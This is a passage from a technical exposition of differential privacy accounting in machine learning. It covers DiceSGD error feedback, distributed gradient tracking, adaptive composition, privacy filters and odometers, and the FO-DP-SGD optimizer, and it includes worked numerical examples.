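Testing only the first release would not reveal a problem. After 100 releases, the reported figure is borderline on the scale of Dong and colleagues, but the actual figure corresponds to no protection.

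The repair is to feed back the noisy release instead of rₜ₋₁, which is a small change to the code. The old part then depends only on the transcript, so the conditional sensitivity is βC and μ ≈ 0.32 after ten steps is correct. However, old noise is now carried forward with the old gradients, and by the tenth release the total noise has a standard deviation of 2.15C instead of C. As a rough check on the privacy figure, Alice's average shift in the tenth release is still 0.65C, leaving aside her effect on the other records' gradients. Dividing the shift by the noise gives 0.65/2.15 ≈ 0.30, just under the 0.32 for the whole transcript.

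Raw momentum can also be private if the accounting uses the growing influence Δₜ, or simply C. The small β then gives it no advantage in sensitivity.

### Error feedback: DiceSGD

Some methods deliberately keep unnoised state for tasks where noisy memory works poorly. Zhang, Bu and colleagues (2023), in *Differentially Private SGD Without Clipping Bias*, use unnoised state to undo the distortion that clipping causes.

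Plain DP-SGD tends towards a point where the clipped gradients average to zero, even though the true gradients may not average to zero there. Suppose a model has one parameter θ, fitted by least squares to the data 0, 0 and 9. The best fit is the mean, 3. The gradients are θ, θ and θ − 9. With clipping norm C = 1, the clipped gradients at θ = 0.5 are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, which sum to zero. More training does not help, because the expected update at that point is zero.

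DiceSGD stores what clipping removes and feeds it back later. Using the full gradients gₜ(xᵢ), an average over a batch of size L, and two clipping norms C₁ and C₂, it computes

$$\begin{aligned}
v_t&=\frac1L\sum_{x_i\in B_t}\mathrm{clip}\big(g_t(x_i),C_1\big)+\mathrm{clip}(e_t,C_2),\\
\theta_{t+1}&=\theta_t-\eta_t\,(v_t+w_t),\\
e_{t+1}&=e_t+\frac1L\sum_{x_i\in B_t}g_t(x_i)-v_t,
\end{aligned}$$

where wₜ is Gaussian noise and eₜ is the stored error, which starts at zero. In the example, the algorithm can now rest at θ = 3. The clipped gradients there are 1, 1 and −1, with an average of 1/3, and a stored error of −1/3 cancels it. Zhang and colleagues show that such a resting point exists whenever C₂ is at least C₁, whatever the data.

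DiceSGD clips the stored error eₜ separately to protect privacy. Classical error feedback adds the error to the gradient before compressing the sum. If DiceSGD similarly added eₜ to each example's gradient before clipping, a change in eₜ could alter all L clipped vectors.

DiceSGD releases the models θₜ but not the stored error eₜ. Fixing the released models fixes the gradients of all shared records, but it does not fix eₜ. If Alice was in an earlier batch, the part that clipping cut from her gradient may still be in eₜ. The query can therefore differ between neighbours in both the current clipped gradients and the stored error.

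Zhang and colleagues bound the second difference by following it from step to step. In their analysis, one record can add at most 2U/L to the difference in each step, where U is the most that clipping can remove from one gradient, and the difference shrinks whenever the algorithm feeds some of the error back. They conclude that T steps are (ε, δ)-private if the noise variance in each coordinate is at least

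$$\frac{32\,T\log(1/\delta)}{N^2\varepsilon^2}\Big(C_1^2+2\min\{L^2C_2^2,\;U^2\}\Big).$$

The theorem assumes that C₁ ≤ C₂, that a batch contains at most a fifth of the data, and that the length and spread of the gradients are bounded. The bound does not need to be known, because the first term in the minimum does not involve it.

Feedback can increase the noise by a large constant factor, although Zhang and colleagues describe the increase as slight. Without feedback, the same formula would contain only C₁². If no gradient is longer than 2C₁, then U = C₁ and the noise grows by a factor of √3 ≈ 1.7. If gradients can reach 11C₁, the factor is about 14. If no limit is known, the bound has to use LC₂, which for L = 1,000 and C₂ = C₁ means about 1,400 times as much noise.

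The proof also has two gaps, the first of which concerns subsampling. In plain DP-SGD, each release has its own random batch, so the chance that Alice was left out reduces the privacy loss bound for each release. In DiceSGD, a single draw can put part of her gradient into the stored error, where it may affect many later releases. The proof applies the reduction to each of those releases, as if they came from separate draws.

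The second gap is the claim that feeding back error always shrinks the difference between the stored errors under D and D′. If C₂ = 1 and a one-dimensional stored error is 5 under D and 6 under D′, clipping turns both into 1. The algorithm then feeds back the same amount in both cases and keeps 4 and 5, which still differ by 1. The amounts fed back stay equal while both errors exceed C₂, but differ once one error falls below it. The noise level in the theorem therefore still needs a complete proof.

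A bound that avoids both gaps is easy to get but hard to use. Fix every batch of the run in advance and let the observer know them, which gives up the subsampling discount. The current gradients can then move vₜ by at most C₁/L. Two vectors of length at most C₂ are at most 2C₂ apart, so the sensitivity is at most

$$\frac{C_1}{L}+2C_2 .$$

For L = 1,000 and C₁ = C₂, this is 2,001 times the sensitivity without feedback. Zhang and colleagues call the result of a conventional analysis extremely loose, so they looked for a special analysis.

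Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a pre-trained vision model for three passes at ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁵. With a clipping norm of 1, DiceSGD raised accuracy over ordinary clipping from 79.0% to 86.3% on CIFAR-100 and from 95.2% to 97.4% on CIFAR-10. Without privacy, accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 92.0%. Lowering the clipping norm to 0.1 hardly changed DiceSGD's results, so the norm needs less tuning. But the comparison is fair only if DiceSGD's noise is enough to guarantee ε = 2, which depends on the privacy proof.

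### Agents that keep their own state

Unnoised state is common in distributed optimization, where several agents, such as hospitals, train a model together without a central server. Each agent keeps its own copy of the model, takes gradient steps on its own data and exchanges messages with its neighbours in the network. The transcript is the list of all messages. An agent adds noise to the messages it sends, but normally keeps computing with its exact internal state.

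If the two datasets differ only at one hospital, fixing the messages also fixes the state of every other hospital, because each has the same data, starting point and incoming messages in both cases. The affected hospital also receives the same messages, but the changed record has affected its state at every step. The bound has to track the difference in that state from step to step, as with raw momentum.

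Chen, Wang and Zhang (2024), in *Differentially Private Distributed Nonconvex Stochastic Optimization with Quantized Communication*, study a basic case. An agent keeps a share 1 − w of its exact state x, takes the remaining share w from its neighbours' messages, and subtracts η times an average gradient over m samples. The messages cancel between the two cases, which leaves

$$\Delta_{k+1}\le(1-w)\,\Delta_k+\frac{\eta R}{m},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta_k\le\frac{\eta R}{m\,w}\big(1-(1-w)^{k}\big),$$

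where Δₖ is the difference in the agent's state after k updates and R is the most that the gradients of the two differing samples can be apart. This is the same geometric sum as in the raw-momentum example, with a different constant in front. By shrinking the step sizes and, if necessary, drawing more samples per step, Chen and colleagues keep the total ε and δ finite over infinitely many steps.

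R is part of the definition of neighbours. Two datasets are neighbours only if the gradients of their differing samples are at most R apart at every possible model. R is not a clipping norm, since the algorithm does not clip. The guarantee does not cover a record unusual enough to exceed this limit.

The derivation also leaves something out. It compares the two gradients at the same model, although the agent's model differs between the two cases. Shared samples then have different gradients as well. If each sample's gradient changes by at most λ times the distance between two models, the corrected recursion is

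$$\Delta_{k+1}\le(1-w+\eta\lambda)\,\Delta_k+\frac{\eta R}{m} .$$

This bound approaches ηR/(m(w − ηλ)) if ηλ < w and grows without limit if ηλ > w. For w = 0.1, η = 0.01 and λ = 5, the limit is twice the published one. In the scheme for which Chen and colleagues prove convergence, η decreases faster than w as the planned number of steps grows, so the correction shrinks in long runs but may matter in short ones.

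Gradient tracking adds a second hidden variable. Besides its model x, each agent keeps a tracker y, which estimates the average gradient over the whole network. At each step the agent updates y with its neighbours' messages, adds its newest gradient and subtracts the one before. Agents send noisy versions of both variables. Chen, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Differentially Private Gradient-Tracking-Based Distributed Stochastic Optimization over Directed Graphs*, define sensitivity with the previous round of messages held fixed. Their bounds amount to a pair of linked recursions:

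$$\|\Delta y_{k+1}\|\le(1-w_y)\|\Delta y_k\|+\frac{2R}{m},\qquad \|\Delta x_{k+1}\|\le(1-w_x)\|\Delta x_k\|+\eta\,\|\Delta y_k\| ,$$

starting from ‖Δx₀‖ = 0 and ‖Δy₀‖ ≤ R/m. The weights w_x and w_y are the shares of an agent's own state that each step replaces. The factor 2 is there because the changed sample may have been in the newest gradient, in the previous one or in both. The noise is Laplace noise, whose tails are heavier than those of Gaussian noise and which allows a guarantee with δ = 0. The agent's total ε is the sum over all steps of ‖Δx‖ and ‖Δy‖, each divided by the scale of its noise.

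These recursions again lack a term for shared samples evaluated at different models, but their bound on the difference in y is looser than necessary. At each step, the agent subtracts the gradient it added at the previous step, so much of the difference in y cancels. If each pair of gradients is at most R/m apart, the difference in y never exceeds 2R/m, while the recursion's bound can grow to 2R/(m w_y), which is ten times as large for w_y = 0.1. With small steps, this extra room in the bound probably covers the missing term.

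*Communication-Efficient Differentially Private Gradient Tracking for Distributed Optimization via Local Updates* (Maithripala, Qiu and Lin, 2026) does include the effect of different models. In this method, agents exchange messages only at every second step and update locally in between. An observer who sees the exact messages and knows the step size and the network's weights can still solve for every missing state and recover each agent's gradients in full. Maithripala and colleagues therefore add noise to both variables in every message, but none to the local steps.

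Two problems are neighbours in their analysis if one agent's objective changes by a linear function, which shifts its gradient by the same vector everywhere. Let R be the maximum length of this shift. From one exchange to the next, the differences obey

$$\begin{pmatrix}\|\Delta x\|\\ \|\Delta y\|\end{pmatrix}_{\text{next}}\le
M\begin{pmatrix}\|\Delta x\|\\ \|\Delta y\|\end{pmatrix},\qquad
M=\begin{pmatrix}\eta\lambda&\eta(1+\eta\lambda)\\ \lambda(1+\eta\lambda)&\eta\lambda(1+\eta\lambda)\end{pmatrix}.$$

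At the first exchange, Δx is at most ηR and Δy is at most (1 + ηλ)R. After an exchange, an agent's new model consists of received messages, which are the same in both cases, minus η times its own tracker, so Δy affects Δx. Δx then affects Δy through the gradients at the new models.

The bound on the differences dies out if ηλ is below (√17 − 3)/4, or about 0.28. The noise can then shrink from round to round as well, as long as it shrinks more slowly than the differences do. If the noise scales start at c_x and c_y and fall by a factor f per round, the privacy loss over infinitely many rounds is at most

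$$\varepsilon=\sqrt d\,R\,\begin{pmatrix}1/c_x&1/c_y\end{pmatrix}\Big(I-\frac{M}{f}\Big)^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}\eta\\ 1+\eta\lambda\end{pmatrix},$$

where d is the number of parameters. For λ = 1 and η = 0.1, the bound on the differences falls in the long run to about 45% of its value with each round. If the noise falls to 81% per round and both scales start equal, the total ε is only about 1.9 times the cost of the first round.

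The result requires smooth objectives, and the convergence proof also assumes they are strongly convex, which rules out most neural networks. Even under these assumptions, the noise in the trackers adds up and moves the agents' common answer away from the true optimum by a random amount. In a simulation with five agents and ε = 1, the method still reached a lower error per exchange than an earlier private method that had no silent steps.

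The definition of neighbours is restrictive because it allows only data changes whose effect on the gradient does not depend on the model's parameters. Suppose each agent fits a linear model to sensor readings. The guarantee covers changing a reading, which shifts the gradient by a constant vector. It generally does not cover changing the position where the sensor took the reading, because the resulting shift depends on the parameters. For the same reason, it does not cover replacing one training example with another in nearly any nonlinear model.

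## Adding up the steps when queries depend on earlier outputs

The conditional sensitivity of a query determines how much one step reveals to an observer who already has the earlier outputs. Composition theorems combine these per-step privacy losses into a total for the whole transcript. Different theorems can give totals that differ by a factor of ten for the same run. Most also require the developer to fix the noise level of every step before training starts.

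### Adaptive composition for RDP

As before, p and p′ are the probability densities of the transcript under neighbours D and D′, and each is a product of one conditional factor per step. Let hₜ be the history o₁, …, oₜ₋₁ before step t. At order α, the expectation inside the Rényi divergence is therefore

$$\mathbb E_{o\sim p'}\!\left[\left(\frac{p(o)}{p'(o)}\right)^{\alpha}\right]=\int\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_t(o_t\mid h_t)^{\alpha}\,p'_t(o_t\mid h_t)^{1-\alpha}\;do_1\cdots do_T .$$

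Suppose that step t satisfies (α, τₜ)-RDP for every possible history:

$$\int p_t(o\mid h)^{\alpha}\,p'_t(o\mid h)^{1-\alpha}\,do\;\le\; e^{(\alpha-1)\tau_t}\qquad\text{for every }h .$$

The proof removes one step at a time, starting from the end.

1. Hold the history h_T fixed and integrate over the last output. Only the last factor contains o_T, and its integral is at most e^{(α−1)τ_T}.
2. This limit is the same number for every h_T, so it comes out of the remaining integral as a constant.
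3. What is left is the same expression for the first T − 1 steps. Repeat until no steps remain.

The expectation is therefore at most e^{(α−1)(τ₁+…+τ_T)}. Taking the logarithm and dividing by α − 1 shows that the whole transcript satisfies (α, τ₁ + … + τ_T)-RDP. Swapping D and D′ gives the other direction.

The second step of the proof requires a bound that holds for every history, not only those of a typical run, because the integral gives a lot of weight to atypical histories. Suppose the first output is normal with variance 1 and has mean 1 under D and mean 0 under D′. The product p^α p′^{1−α} is then proportional to a normal density centred at α. At α = 6, most of the integral comes from outputs near 6, which are very unlikely under either dataset. If the privacy guarantee of the second training step fails only after such an output, the RDP bound can still fail.

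The sensitivity bounds, C for plain DP-SGD and βC for queries that mix in old noisy outputs, meet this condition because they hold for every transcript.

The proof is even shorter for pure differential privacy (δ = 0). For a fixed transcript, the logarithm of p/p′ is a sum with one term per step, and each term is at most εₜ. Brown and Provan give this proof for two algorithms, and they too require the second to be private for every fixed output of the first.

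### One hundred Gaussian steps

*Basic composition* adds up both parameters. If step t is (εₜ, δₜ)-differentially private for every history, the transcript is (Σεₜ, Σδₜ)-differentially private.

*Advanced composition* accepts a little more δ in return for a smaller ε. In the form given by Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues (2023), in *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy*, the transcript is (ε, δ′ + Σδₜ)-differentially private for any δ′ > 0, with

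$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{2\log(1/\delta')\sum_t\varepsilon_t^2}+\sum_t\varepsilon_t\,\frac{e^{\varepsilon_t}-1}{e^{\varepsilon_t}+1}.$$

For many small, equal steps, ε grows with the square root of the number of steps. Some outputs are more likely under D and others under D′, so the evidence partly cancels.

For μ-GDP the rule is

$$\mu^2=\sum_t\mu_t^2 .$$

When the queries are fixed in advance, the rule follows from Pythagoras' theorem. The releases form one Gaussian vector, and switching datasets shifts coordinate t by at most μₜ standard deviations, so the whole vector shifts by at most √(Σμₜ²). Dong and colleagues proved that the rule also holds for queries that depend on earlier outputs.

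Consider 100 Gaussian steps with μ = 0.1 each (σ = 10), no subsampling and a total δ of 10⁻⁵.

| Method | Working | Total ε |
|---|---|---:|
| Basic composition | δₜ = 10⁻⁷, so the exact Gaussian formula gives εₜ ≈ 0.447; 100 × 0.447 | 44.7 |
| Advanced composition | δ′ = 5 × 10⁻⁶ and δₜ = 5 × 10⁻⁸, so εₜ ≈ 0.461; 22.8 + 10.5 | about 33 |
| RDP, original conversion | τ = 100 × 0.005α = α/2; α/2 + 11.51/(α − 1) is smallest at α ≈ 5.80 | 5.30 |
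| μ-GDP, exact conversion | μ = √(100 × 0.01) = 1 | 4.38 |

The 100 steps together are exactly as private as a single release at σ = 1, and the last two figures are the same for both.

The first two rules give loose bounds because they reduce each step to a single pair (εₜ, δₜ). The privacy loss of an output is the logarithm of p/p′ at that output. In a Gaussian step with μ = 0.1, the loss is normally distributed with mean 0.005 and standard deviation 0.1. A loss of 0.447 is more than four standard deviations above the mean, yet basic composition assumes a loss that large at all 100 steps. Advanced composition allows for cancellation, but it still treats a typical loss as about 0.46 in size. The actual total over the 100 steps has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1.

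The μ-GDP rule is much less useful with random batches. Regehr, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* that for a simple Gaussian step with Poisson subsampling, the smallest valid μ is 1/σ however small the sampling probability is. Converting each step to μ-GDP would lose the whole benefit of subsampling, so DP-SGD accounting uses RDP or the full privacy loss distribution of each step. If the developer fixes these distributions in advance, software can combine them by convolution to any desired precision, even though the queries are adaptive.

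### Choosing the noise level along the way

A developer may prefer to choose the noise level after seeing how training goes. *Concentrated Differentially Private Gradient Descent with Adaptive per-Iteration Privacy Budget* (Lee and Kifer, 2018) argues that early gradients are large and tolerate a lot of noise, while later ones are small and need more accurate measurement.

It is hard to tell when to switch, because a gradient can still point in a useful direction when the noise is ten times as long. In one of their runs, the true gradient shrank in length from 0.73 to 0.05 over ten steps, while the noise stayed at about 0.5, but the training loss fell at every step, from 0.693 to 0.375.

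Their algorithm therefore tests each noisy gradient. It uses part of the step's privacy budget to measure the gradient and another part to choose privately among several step sizes, one of which is zero. If it chooses zero, the gradient was probably too noisy, and the algorithm raises the budget for measuring it.

Lee and Kifer measure this budget by ρ. A step uses ρ if its RDP bound is at most αρ at every order α, so a Gaussian step uses ρ = μ²/2. When the algorithm raises the budget from ρ to ρ⁺, it keeps the old measurement, takes a second one that uses ρ⁺ − ρ, and averages the two with weights proportional to the budget each used. The average has noise variance Δ²/(2ρ⁺), where Δ is the sensitivity, the same as a single measurement that uses ρ⁺. Averaging is post-processing, so starting with too small a ρ wastes none of the budget used to measure the gradient.

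However, a step's privacy parameter depends on earlier outputs, and the composition lemma that Lee and Kifer quote assumes two fixed parameters. In the RDP proof, the bound on the last factor becomes e^{(α−1)τ_T(h)}, which varies with the history h, so we can no longer factor it out of the integral.

The remedy is to put the cost inside the integral from the start. For each history, the factor p^α p′^{1−α}, multiplied by e^{−(α−1)τₜ(h)}, integrates to at most 1. Removing the steps from the end as before gives

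$$\mathbb E_{o\sim p'}\!\left[\left(\frac{p(o)}{p'(o)}\right)^{\alpha}\exp\!\Big(-(\alpha-1)\sum_t\tau_t(h_t)\Big)\right]\le 1 .$$

Suppose a rule stops the run early enough to keep Στₜ at or below B on every possible transcript. The exponential is then always at least e^{−(α−1)B}, and the transcript satisfies (α, B)-RDP. Within that limit, the developer can set the noise by any rule that depends only on earlier outputs. Whitehouse and colleagues prove a more general result that also allows each step a small probability of unlimited privacy loss.

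Taylor, Vippathalla and Coon (2026) point out in *Realisation-Level Privacy Filtering* that the developer generally has to choose α before the run. If each step's privacy loss is fixed in advance, the developer can compute the total at every order and pick the best one at the end, but when the losses are adaptive, the stopping rule enforces a limit at only one order. A poor choice of α gives a looser bound. In the 100-step example, α = 20 gives ε ≈ 10.6 instead of 5.30. Plain Gaussian steps do not require this choice, because a limit on Σμₜ² bounds the RDP loss at all orders at once. The same approach does not work for subsampled steps, because their RDP curves have different shapes.

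### Filters and odometers

*Privacy Odometers and Filters* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2016) introduced two tools for runs in which each step's privacy parameters can depend on earlier outputs. A privacy filter has a preset budget (ε, δ). Before each step, it checks the parameters of the past steps and the proposed step against this budget, and either allows the step or halts the run. A privacy odometer has no preset budget. It gives a running upper bound on the actual privacy loss that holds throughout the run with probability at least 1 − δ.

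With basic composition, both tools add up the privacy parameters of the steps run so far. Rogers and colleagues show that inserting these parameters into the advanced composition formula can fail.

Advanced composition limits the chance that the privacy loss is too high after a fixed number of steps, but an analyst who may stop at any time can check the loss after every step. Rogers and colleagues construct an analyst who repeatedly asks for the same secret bit. Each answer is correct with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε), so each one moves the privacy loss up or down by ε. The analyst stops as soon as the loss is unusually high for the number of answers so far. Applying advanced composition to that number of answers then understates the loss.

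Over n rounds, the analyst has roughly log n nearly independent chances to stop when the privacy loss is high. A valid odometer must therefore have log(log(n)/δ) where advanced composition has log(1/δ), up to constants. The difference is usually small. For n = 10⁶ and δ = 10⁻⁷, the extra log n factor raises the square-root term by about 8%.

A filter avoids this problem because it only has to keep the privacy loss below one limit, chosen in advance. Choosing when to stop helps the analyst only if the loss has crossed that limit. A symmetric random walk is at most twice as likely to reach a fixed level at some point as to end at or above it, so the analyst gains little by checking at every step.

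The first filters had large constants. Consider 100 steps that each satisfy pure differential privacy with εₜ = 0.1, and let δ = 10⁻⁵. If everything is fixed in advance, advanced composition gives ε ≈ 5.30. The filter of Rogers and colleagues allows all 100 steps only if the budget is at least 7.98. Whitehouse and colleagues closed this gap. For pure steps, their filter allows the next step as long as

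$$\sqrt{2\log(1/\delta)\sum_t\varepsilon_t^2}+\frac12\sum_t\varepsilon_t^2\le\varepsilon,$$

with the next step included in both sums. A budget of 5.30 is again enough for 100 steps.

Whitehouse and colleagues also improved the odometers. The table applies several formulas to the same kind of step. The original odometer depends on the dataset's size, which is a million records here, and both newer odometers are tuned for step 100.

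| Bound on ε | 50 steps | 100 steps | 400 steps |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Basic composition | 5.00 | 10.0 | 40.0 |
| Advanced composition, number of steps fixed in advance | 3.64 | 5.30 | 11.6 |
| Original odometer (Rogers and colleagues) | 7.28 | 10.4 | 46.5 |
| "Filter" odometer (Whitehouse and colleagues) | 3.85 | 5.30 | 14.0 |
| "Mixture" odometer (Whitehouse and colleagues) | 3.97 | 5.73 | 12.6 |

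The original odometer gives a worse bound than basic composition in all three columns. The "filter" odometer is a straight line in Σεₜ² that touches the advanced composition curve at the chosen point and lies above it everywhere else. The "mixture" odometer is slightly above the curve at that point but stays closer to it in long runs than the filter odometer does. No odometer can match the advanced composition curve at every point, for the reason Rogers and colleagues found.

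### Why adaptive Gaussian steps lose nothing

For μ-GDP, the bound on total privacy loss is the same whether each step's μₜ is fixed in advance or chosen based on earlier outputs. Smith and Thakurta (2022) proved in *Fully Adaptive Composition for Gaussian Differential Privacy* that if a filter keeps Σμₜ² at or below μ₀², the whole interaction is μ₀-GDP. Koskela and colleagues found a different proof at the same time.

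Smith and Thakurta show that one can simulate the whole interaction from a single Gaussian release. Let b = 0 stand for D and b = 1 for D′. We can simulate the output of any μ-GDP algorithm from a normal draw with mean bμ and variance 1, so we only need to consider an analyst who asks for such draws and picks each μₜ after seeing the earlier answers. We rescale the budget to μ₀ = 1.

The simulator's only information about b is the number W₀ = b + Z₀, where Z₀ is standard normal noise. If it answered every request with μₜW₀, each answer would have the right mean, bμₜ, but the answers would share the same noise. To cancel the resulting correlations, the simulator adds further noise with covariance matrix I − μμᵀ, where μ is the vector of all the μₜ. Such noise exists whenever Σμₜ² ≤ 1, which is the filter's condition.

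The simulator must draw the extra noise for the first answer before the analyst has chosen μ₂. This is possible because the covariance of the first t noise terms depends only on μ₁, …, μₜ, so the simulator can draw them one at a time. Suppose the analyst begins with μ₁ = 0.6, and let V₁ and V₂ be fresh standard normal draws. The first answer is

$$W_1=0.6\,W_0+0.8\,V_1 .$$

If the analyst then asks for μ₂ = 0.8, which uses up the budget, the second answer is 0.8W₀ − 0.6V₁. If the analyst asks for μ₂ = 0.3, the second answer is 0.3W₀ − 0.225V₁ + 0.927V₂. In both cases the second answer has mean bμ₂ and variance 1, and its noise is independent of the noise in the first answer.

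The argument works for every value of μ₂, so it does not matter how the analyst chooses it. The whole interaction is post-processing of W₀, a single release with μ = 1.

A developer with a total budget of μ = 1 can start with 50 steps at μ = 0.1, which use half of the squared budget. If progress stalls, the developer can halve the noise and take another 12 steps at μ = 0.2. At δ = 10⁻⁵, the total is at most ε = 4.38, the same bound as for 100 steps at μ = 0.1. Whitehouse and colleagues note that filters for μ-GDP cannot handle an algorithm with a small chance of revealing a record outright, because no finite μ describes it.

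### Exact accounting fails when costs are adaptive

Regehr and colleagues (2026) and, independently, Tran, Koskela and colleagues in *f-Differential Privacy Filters* (2026) proved that a filter built from exact privacy loss distributions is not valid in general. Such a filter would combine the distributions of all steps so far with that of the next step, and halt before the result exceeds the budget.

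Tran and colleagues give a counterexample in which every step is a subsampled Gaussian that includes each record with probability 0.5. The first step has μ = 1.3 before subsampling. The analyst then chooses between two continuations: two steps at μ = 2, or one step at μ = 0.1 and one at μ = 10. Neither continuation is worse for privacy at every false positive rate. An attacker who tolerates almost no false positives learns more from the step at μ = 10, and one who tolerates many learns more from the two steps at μ = 2.

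The filter checks each complete path separately, and both paths stay within the budget. But after seeing the first output, the analyst can pick the continuation that adds more to the evidence from that output. The resulting mixture of paths reveals more than the budget allows.

Regehr and colleagues show exactly when this cannot happen. Apart from some degenerate cases, the exact filter is valid for every budget only if any two combinations of the allowed steps can be ranked, so that one is at least as private as the other against every attacker. Gaussian steps without subsampling pass, since a smaller μ is always better. Steps with pure differential privacy fail, because combinations of them can cross. (Tran and colleagues proved a similar ranking result, but Regehr and colleagues found a gap in that argument. The counterexample stands without it.)

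Regehr and colleagues prove that, for an (ε, δ) budget and up to k steps that are symmetric between D and D′, the exact filter still guarantees (χ(ε + 1), χδ)-differential privacy, where χ grows at most like log k. They do not know whether the logarithm is necessary.

They also built a valid filter that recovers much of the lost efficiency. After each step, it sets the remaining budget to the largest μ that, combined with that step's exact loss distribution, still fits within the previous budget. For pure-DP steps with small ε, this uses about ε² of the squared budget per step, compared with (π/2)ε² for the standard method, which first converts each step to μ-GDP. With εₜ = 0.1 and a budget of μ = 1, the standard method allows 63 steps and the new filter allows roughly 100.

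No comparable filter exists yet for subsampled Gaussian steps. Tran and colleagues derived an approximate one from a central limit theorem, but it underestimates the privacy loss at realistic sampling rates. A developer who adapts the noise in DP-SGD still has to use an RDP filter and accept a looser bound. If the noise schedule is fixed in advance, exact accounting remains valid.

### Conditional composition

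The theorems so far need a bound that holds for every history. In some methods, a few extremely unlikely histories make a step much less private, and these histories then determine the worst-case bound used for every run.

Choquette-Choo, Ganesh and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy Amplification for Matrix Mechanisms*, allow such histories to break the bound. Fix neighbours D and D′, and divide the possible histories into good and bad ones. Suppose that a run on D ever reaches a bad history with probability at most δ′. Suppose also that after every good history, step t is at least as private as some reference step that does not depend on the history. If δ_ref(ε) is the exact privacy curve of all the reference steps combined, then the real transcript satisfies

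$$\delta(\varepsilon)\le\delta_{\text{ref}}(\varepsilon)+\delta' .$$

The same must hold with D and D′ exchanged.

The proof uses the fact that δ(ε) is the average of max(0, 1 − e^{ε−L}) over runs on D, where L is the privacy loss. The term being averaged never exceeds 1, so the runs that reach a bad history contribute at most δ′ in total, even if L is infinite. Ordinary adaptive composition applies to the other runs.

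In the example with 100 Gaussian steps, if μₜ is 0.1 except after a set of bad histories with total probability at most 10⁻⁶, when it may be 1, then assuming the worst case at every step gives a total μ of 10, which is useless. Conditional composition reserves 10⁻⁶ of the total δ for the bad histories and leaves 9 × 10⁻⁶ for the good ones. The total ε is then 4.40, compared with 4.38 when there are no bad histories.

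The hard part is bounding the probability of a bad history. The bound must hold for every pair of neighbours, so seeing no bad history in the actual run, or in a thousand simulated ones, doesn't prove it. Choquette-Choo and colleagues prove such bounds for random batches combined with correlated noise, where earlier outputs can give information about which batches contained a record.

### Guarantees given after the fact

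An odometer's figure becomes known only during the run. Several recent papers study what that figure guarantees and whether taking the actual outputs into account can lower it.

One common definition requires that the actual privacy loss exceed the reported ε with probability at most δ. Räisä, Koskela and Honkela (2026), in *Accuracy-First Rényi Differential Privacy and Post-Processing Immunity*, show that post-processing can break this guarantee when δ > 0. Take an algorithm that reports ε = log 2 and has three possible outputs:

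| Output | Probability under D | Probability under D′ |
|---|---:|---:|
| A | 0.01 | 0 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.49 | 0.75 |

Only output A has a loss above log 2, so the definition holds with δ = 0.01. If we merge A and B into a single output, its probabilities are 0.51 and 0.25. Their ratio is 2.04, so the loss now exceeds log 2 with probability 0.51. Merging outputs cannot reveal anything new to an observer, so this increase is a flaw in the definition. Ordinary (ε, δ)-differential privacy still holds after the merge with δ = 0.01.

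Räisä and colleagues instead require the average of (p/p′)^α e^{−(α−1)τ} to be at most 1, where τ is the reported total. This is the same inequality that justified adaptive RDP costs. They count τ as part of the output because it can itself reveal something about the data. They prove that this guarantee still holds after post-processing and that one can add up the reported costs of successive steps. If τ can never exceed some limit, the algorithm also satisfies ordinary RDP with that limit as its cost.

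*Private Hyperparameter Tuning with Ex-Post Guarantee* (Ghazi et al., 2025) proposed the same definition in parallel and built a filter on it. The filter allows a step only if the remaining privacy budget is at least the largest privacy loss the step could report. It then deducts only the loss actually reported, leaving the rest for later steps.

These guarantees suit a developer who wants the strongest privacy that still meets an accuracy target. Räisä and colleagues generated synthetic census data from noisy statistics, starting with very strong noise and lowering it in up to seven stages until a classifier trained on the synthetic data was accurate enough. Each stage combined the old and new measurements using Lee and Kifer's weighted averaging. The validation data were also private, but each record could be in only the training set or the validation set, so the reported privacy loss is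 the larger of the two sets' privacy losses, not their sum.

Taylor and colleagues show that privacy can easily fail if we compute the privacy loss from the outputs themselves and continue for longer when the noise happened to hide the data well. Suppose each step reveals Alice's record with probability 10⁻⁵ and otherwise outputs nothing. A naive filter allows the next step if that step has at most a δ = 10⁻⁵ chance of pushing the loss over the limit. As long as nothing has leaked, the loss so far is zero, so the filter always continues. After 100,000 steps, the probability that the record has been revealed is 63%, and it approaches 100% as the steps continue.

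The paper's own filter sets a maximum number of steps in advance and decides whether there will be a next step before it reads the current output. It guarantees (ε, δ)-differential privacy for any type of step, but it must track the privacy loss for every pair of neighbouring datasets, which seems impractical for a large neural network.

Taylor, Vippathalla and Coon (2026), in *An Information Hierarchy of Privacy Filters and Odometers*, compare procedures that use only the rules for choosing each step, procedures that also use the noise levels chosen during the run, and procedures that use the outputs as well. Each addition of information can improve a filter or an odometer by an arbitrarily large factor. For instance, the expected peak error of an odometer that uses the noise levels but not the outputs can grow like the square root of the number of steps, while the error of one that also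 uses the outputs stays bounded. These results concern specially constructed processes and don't estimate the gain for a typical training run.

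## Mixing earlier outputs into the query before the noise

Two optimizers published in May 2026, FO-DP-SGD and SMA-DP-SGD, combine earlier noisy outputs with the current clipped sum before adding noise. They weight the clipped sum by β, which is below 1, so the query's conditional sensitivity is βC and the same amount of noise protects each record better than in DP-SGD. Plain DP-SGD could provide the same protection with more noise, so the mixing is useful only if it gives a better model for the same privacy loss.

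### How FO-DP-SGD works

Partohaghighi and Marcia (2026), in *Deep Learning under Fractional-Order Differential Privacy*, introduced FO-DP-SGD. The name refers to fractional calculus, in which a derivative of non-integer order depends on a function's whole past, with weights that fall as a power of the elapsed time. At step t, FO-DP-SGD computes

$$r_t=\beta s_t+(1-\beta)\,u(h_t),\qquad o_t=r_t+z_t,\qquad \theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\frac{\eta}{L}\,o_t ,$$

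where sₜ is the clipped sum, hₜ the transcript, zₜ Gaussian noise of standard deviation σC per coordinate, and oₜ the released output. The memory u(hₜ) is a weighted average of the last K − 1 outputs. At the first step there are none, and the query is βs₀.

The output from j steps ago gets a weight proportional to

$$(j+1)^{a-1}\,e^{-c_j j},$$

where a is the fractional order, between 0 and 1, and cⱼ ≥ 0 is a damping rate. The main experiments use K = 8 and a = 0.8. Without damping, the seven weights then range from 17% for the newest output to 13% for the oldest, so the memory is close to a plain average.

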